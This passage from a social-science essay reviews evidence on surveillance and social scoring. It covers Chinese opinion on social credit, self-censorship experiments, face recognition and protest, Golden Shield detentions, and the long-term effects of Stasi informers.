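Telling participants that they could appeal to a human official raised their trust only slightly, though appeals can still correct a decision whether or not people trust the system. In Britain, many preferred a human caseworker even if the AI was just as fast and accurate. The choices were hypothetical, so they may not predict what someone with rent due would accept. But claimants in both countries were free to say what they thought, and half of the British sample was receiving Universal Credit, the main benefit for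 people on low incomes.

### Approval of social credit in China

Surveys in China find much more enthusiasm. *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka, 2019) found that about 80% of roughly 2,200 internet users approved of social credit and only about 1% disapproved. Approval was strongest among wealthier, better-educated and urban people, who are the most likely to have good records and benefit from the system's rewards. Several kinds of scheme were running at the time, so respondents may have been thinking of a shopping app's loyalty points or of the court blacklist.

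MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020) cautions that it is hard to get an objective view of what Chinese people think about such subjects. Fear is one reason. Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hide their views, without asking anyone to reveal a particular opinion. Each person in one group reports how many of three harmless statements they agree with, and the average is, say, 1.5. A second group gets the same three plus "I support the government" and averages 2.1. The difference of 0.6 implies that 60% support the government. If 85% say they do when asked directly, about 25% are hiding that they don't.

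Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) ran four such experiments in China and found gaps of about 25 percentage points on standard questions about support for the regime. If the same gap applied to Kostka's survey, approval would drop from 80% to about 55%, still a majority. The real gap could be smaller, because social credit is probably a less sensitive subject than the regime. Robinson and Tannenberg also found that wealthy and urban people concealed the most, so part of the higher approval among better-off citizens may reflect greater caution.

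Approval is also high partly because people know little about the system's repressive potential. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, surveyed 750 college students in three regions and told a randomly chosen group that the state could use the system for repression. *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a Stanford research brief from SCCEI, reports that this lowered support by 12%. Telling students that the system maintains social order did not raise support, perhaps because they had heard it so often. Only about 18 of 650 state media reports on social credit (2.8%) included anything negative.

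Guarded answers distort this experiment less than an ordinary survey. Frightened students would overstate their support whether or not they had read about repression, so comparing the two groups cancels out much of the exaggeration. If reading about repression itself frightened students, the true fall in support was probably larger than the measured 12%. The main weakness is that students answered immediately after reading, and the effect may have worn off within days. Guo and Kostka add in *Knowing Is Disturbing* that governments hide most digital control while propaganda makes it seem normal.

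When people approve of a system without knowing it is repressive, their approval is poor evidence that they accept repression. Totalitarian rulers also wanted a different kind of support, since they expected people to embrace the regime's aims knowingly.

### Self-censorship

Xu and colleagues argue that digital repression stays popular partly because it is invisible and affects few people. But hiding surveillance also weakens its deterrent effect, because people who do not know they are being watched have no reason to be careful. Similarly, in Tirole's model, a score changes behaviour only if people know what it rewards.

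Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) tested how people respond when they know they may be monitored. She reminded some of 255 American participants that the government may monitor what people do online, then showed all of them a made-up Facebook post about air strikes on Islamic State. The reminder made people less willing to speak up mainly if they thought such surveillance was justified and believed most others disagreed with them. The effect on supporters of surveillance is a little surprising, but people who accept monitoring as legitimate may also care more about looking respectable. Participants only said what they would do, and few Americans expect the police to visit over a Facebook comment.

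Lauren Young (2019) ran an experiment with 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe, where dissent was dangerous. Participants who did an exercise that made them mildly afraid were substantially less willing to express dissent, both in hypothetical questions and in real choices they made during the study. The experiment did not involve surveillance, but it suggests that fear can silence even people who have already taken a side, and that monitoring can silence them by making them afraid, whether or not it would ever catch them.

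People are not always so cautious, even in China. Fisman, Li and Miao (2025), in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, showed people short videos about a proposed public security law, which covers policing, and then let them send the government their opinion through an official consultation. The figures imply that about 7% of those who saw nationalist videos supporting the law sent criticism, compared with about 18% of those who saw critical videos and about 11% of those who saw neither. People may have been this willing to criticize the law because an official consultation is a relatively safe place to do it.

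*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes how Chinese citizens wear masks, use coded language and move from public posts to private chats, so silence in public does not necessarily mean that people have stopped talking. They change their behaviour where the system can see it, which may satisfy a regime that only wants public quiet. A regime that wants to change what people believe would need their caution to become a habit. Friedrich and Brzezinski expected that to take a generation, so a survey experiment of about twenty minutes is too short to show whether it happens.

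## Statistical studies of populations under surveillance

If caution does become a habit, it will show up over years and across whole towns, too slowly for an experiment to detect. Economists and political scientists have looked for such effects by comparing places or periods with more surveillance to those with less. The main difficulty is that governments choose where to watch. Police buy cameras where they expect trouble, so a city with many cameras may also have many protests, even if the cameras prevent some. A good study needs a difference in surveillance that arose for reasons unrelated to how residents were going to behave.

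### Face recognition and protest in Chinese cities

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses weather data to study the relationship between unrest and government purchases of face recognition in China. The researchers collected 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database that classifies news reports around the world. Among nearly three million government contracts, they identified about 28,000 in which police and other security bodies bought from face-recognition companies. They could then track unrest and purchases by quarter in each prefecture, the level of government between province and county.

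When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (the usual measure of how much figures vary), police purchases of equipment rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Simply comparing well-equipped and poorly equipped prefectures would therefore be misleading.

Beraja and colleagues used weather, which police cannot control, to test whether face recognition reduces unrest in China. When people are protesting elsewhere in the country, conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether they also protest in a particular city. The researchers worked out which weather tended to go with unrest and found that it had less effect where police had already bought more face recognition. Each extra standard deviation of past purchases cut the effect by about a quarter, so weather that would bring eight extra incidents to one prefecture would bring about six to a prefecture with purchases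 one standard deviation higher. Where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by more than half. Cameras without the software made no clear difference.

Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as banks, hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, which counts against the idea that modern, well-run cities are just calmer. But the purchases, unlike the weather, are not random. A police force that invests heavily in face recognition may also put pressure on activists' employers, and the effect of that pressure would be mistaken for an effect of the software. Weather also hardly predicts local unrest unless the researchers combine it with unrest elsewhere, so their measure does not depend on random weather alone.

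Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests. Nearly half were threats, such as to boycott something, and the rest were demands. The results are similar for all three types, but the data come from news reports, and reporters may also become more careful in a city full of cameras. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

The study did find that police purchases improved the technology. Companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and some of these were for commercial customers. Spending on repression may therefore help fund better tools for it, which supports the argument that automation could help regimes last.

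People still have to act on what surveillance software finds. According to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), the sociologist Han Zhang of Brown University used 51,611 Chinese procurement contracts to study how cities supervise these people. Grid workers, who monitor households and settle disputes, must now carry phones that track their movements and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities that monitored their grid workers digitally had significantly fewer protests.

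This partly answers Lian's point that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, although phone tracking is better at exposing workers who stay at home than those who walk the route and report nothing. The cities also chose whether to track their workers, and a city government keen enough to do so probably took other steps against protest.

### Arrests in place of welfare

Protests might become rarer because people are more content or because the most likely organisers are in prison. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that surveillance moves a dictator from keeping people content to imprisoning opponents. A ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from people who merely grumble has to keep everyone fairly satisfied, usually through welfare and public services, so that the grumblers stay at home when the committed opponents start a protest. Once surveillance identifies the committed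 opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

Suppose a county of 100,000 people has 100 committed opponents. Welfare worth 50 yuan a person costs 5 million yuan, while arresting and holding someone costs 20,000. If police know exactly whom to arrest, they spend 2 million. If only a quarter of the people they arrest are committed opponents, they need 400 arrests, which cost 8 million, more than welfare. In this example, arrests are cheaper than welfare when more than 40% of the people arrested are committed opponents.

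Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield, a police project that connects population databases, internet monitoring and identity checks at hotels and stations. For example, if someone on its watch list books a ticket to Beijing to petition the central government, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. The project reached different counties at different times, so Xu could subtract the change in counties without the system from the change over the same years in counties with it.

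The first comparison used county budgets from 1994 to 2007. In counties where the first phase was complete by 2005, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 4% to 12% more than elsewhere, depending on the statistical model. The extra security spending came to about 29 million yuan a year per county, while welfare spending fell about 31 million yuan behind that of other counties and agricultural spending about 10 million behind. Welfare spending still grew, but more slowly. Because these shortfalls exceeded the extra security spending, Xu argues that the counties were not just moving money from one budget to another.

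The second phase put street cameras into 660 pilot counties. Xu counted detentions in a database of political prisoners kept by a commission of the US Congress, which lists 4,531 with usable details from 2006 to 2017. An average county had 0.13 detentions a year, and the cameras added about 0.1, almost doubling the number.

Across the pilot counties, that is roughly 63 more known political detentions a year. In Xinjiang, officials sent about 250 times that many people to camps in one week. The database certainly misses cases, but the cameras seem to have helped police pick out a small number of people, as an authoritarian ruler would want.

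Xu inferred which places had completed the first phase from an award that the Ministry of Public Security gave to about 40 prefectures in 2006 for excellent work. This weakens the evidence on spending, because police chiefs good enough to win the award may also have been good at getting larger budgets. The spending data also end only two years after completion. The evidence on public services in the second phase is weaker still. Pilot counties had about 2% fewer hospital beds than the comparison predicts, but no fewer welfare centres or school pupils. The largest falls were in cotton and oil crops, possibly only because the pilot counties were urbanising faster.

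By 2017 the pilot counties had about as many political prisoners as the others. Xu suggests that police had already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. The other counties may also have adopted the cameras by then, because the pilots were meant to demonstrate them to the rest of the country.

Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that surveillance makes Chinese citizens more obedient in everyday matters because they check themselves and watch one another. They add that the effect weakens as people get used to surveillance and reassess the risks of disobeying.

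The political scientist Anita Gohdes (2020) found something similar to Xu's result in the Syrian civil war. A larger share of the government's killings targeted particular people where the internet was more accessible, probably because the regime could learn more about them. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright (2020) compared dictatorships worldwide between 2000 and 2017 and found that those that survived had used more digital repression, on average, than those that fell. This is weak evidence that digital repression helped them survive, since a secure and wealthy regime can also afford more technology, and the measure of digital repression relies on experts' ratings.

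### What Stasi informers left behind

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) examines whether people who had lived among more informers still differed from others after the Stasi was gone. It combines the number of informers in each county in the 1980s with a household survey that began covering East Germany in June 1990 and followed the same people for 20 years. The average county had 38 active informers per 10,000 residents, with a range of 12 to 103.

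Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of East German district borders. Each Stasi district office decided how to watch its own territory, while the central government in Berlin settled nearly everything else. The neighbouring counties therefore had the same laws and similar economies, but could have quite different numbers of informers. To remove purely local reasons for a high number, the researchers predicted each county's figure from the average of the other counties in its district. They also checked that counties with more informers in the 1980s had not already differed from their neighbours in the 1920s and 1930s, for instance in unemployment or voter turnout.

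An increase of one standard deviation in informers, about 14 per 10,000 residents, reduced trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation. People were 4.5 percentage points less likely to intend to vote and earned 84 euros less a month, about the loss economists would expect from 0.6 fewer years of schooling. They also spent more time unemployed and were less likely to be self-employed. The effects on trust and civic life appeared before the economic ones, which fits the idea that distrust caused some of the later economic losses.

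The border comparison has limited power because district borders added little to the differences between neighbouring counties. Those differences were about 12 informers per 10,000 residents within the same district and 15 across a district border. Every county had informers, so the study can compare heavy surveillance with heavier surveillance but cannot show how East Germans would have turned out without the Stasi.

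D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber (2022) used the same measure of informers, the same household survey and a similar border comparison in *Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)*, and got partly different results. They found that people from heavily watched counties were more conformist decades later, but not poorer.

| Outcome in counties with more informers | Lichter and colleagues | D’Acunto and colleagues |
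|---|---|---|
| Trust | Lower | No relation |
| Income | 84 euros a month lower | No significant effect |
| Education | Lower | No significant effect on tertiary education |
| Moving away after 1989 | Little difference | Population fell less than elsewhere |

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), an earlier version of the Stasi study, reported that more people left the heavily watched counties. Researchers have thus reached three different conclusions about migration.

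Differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement. D'Acunto and colleagues looked only at heads of household and did not use the district average to correct for local causes, a step that increased the effects in the other study. A result that is not statistically significant also doesn't rule out a real loss of income. But two careful teams with largely the same data disagree about trust and income, so the 84-euro figure is less certain than it looks.

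The evidence of conformity is more directly relevant to whether caution becomes a habit. Where there were one standard deviation more informers, people were 3.7 percentage points less likely to place themselves on the far left or far right. They went to church less often, although they were no less religious, and described themselves as less impulsive and inquisitive. They were also a third more likely to put money into fixed-interest savings.

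D'Acunto and colleagues think surveillance made people conform permanently to the norms of the time. This doesn't quite fit the result on politics, because the far left was the official position in East Germany, and someone loyal to the old norms would have stayed there. A habit of not standing out, whatever the current norm, would explain it better. The team also tested many outcomes, from vegetarianism to opinions about the euro, and some of the results could be significant by chance.

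### Which kind of control the results fit

The findings from the Chinese studies mostly fit authoritarian rule. Police bought face recognition after unrest, the unrest then declined, and arrests rose among a small number of activists. These results don't suggest that the authorities were trying to change what the other residents believed.

Damage to trust between private persons is closer to what Arendt and Tirole would expect from more comprehensive control. Arendt thought that total domination depended on isolating people from one another, and in Tirole's model guilt by association can make people drop even close friends. But the informer figures date from the 1980s, when East Germany was post-totalitarian in Linz's sense and its rulers mostly settled for outward conformity. Surveillance can apparently damage private life even when rulers have given up on changing people's beliefs, so lower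 trust is better evidence of how far a system reaches into people's lives than of what its rulers are trying to achieve.

Software might not have the same effect. The Stasi's informers were colleagues, neighbours and friends, and much of the damage probably came from people not knowing which of them reported to the police. Cameras do not create that uncertainty, so digital surveillance could leave friendships largely intact, unless a score also counted whom people spend time with.

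The closest case to a penalty list comes from Venezuela. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office and distributed their names to government offices using a simple program called Maisanta. Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues (2011), cited by Xu, found that after the list came out, these voters' earnings fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. Although the program made no predictions, it linked people's politics to their working lives, which is the link that matters for distinguishing totalitarian from authoritarian control.

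### Data that could measure scoring

Apart from the Venezuelan case, these studies measure surveillance, mostly by police. None of them measures scoring in credit, work or welfare. Their results do not automatically apply to such scoring, because a benefit office aims to recover money and has little interest in public order.

To measure the effects of scoring, researchers would need each person's score and its date, the threshold for flagging, and a record of what the office did next. They would also need to know how the person behaved over the following years in areas the score was not supposed to affect, such as voting, joining a union or trusting the neighbours. Households just above a threshold are nearly identical to those just below it, so a later difference between them would probably come from the flag. If flagged households only reported their income more carefully, scoring would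 control only that behaviour, but if they also stopped signing petitions, its effects would extend well beyond it, into politics.

Such a study would have to be large. With 500 households on each side of the threshold, it would probably miss any fall in turnout smaller than about nine percentage points. Detecting a one-point fall would take about 39,000 households on each side. France's family benefits fund scores more than enough households, but researchers would still have to link the scores to surveys or voting records, which privacy law rightly makes difficult.

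Comparing households just above and below a threshold would miss people who were never flagged because they had already changed their behaviour, like a claimant who puts off moving house to protect her score. To find them, researchers would need surveys from before and after scoring began, in places that introduced it at different times. The city points schemes in China might have been suitable, although respondents would have had reason to be careful about their answers. A welfare agency elsewhere could get better evidence by introducing its next score in randomly chosen offices first, much as Douglas County chose at random which child protection teams could see the scores.
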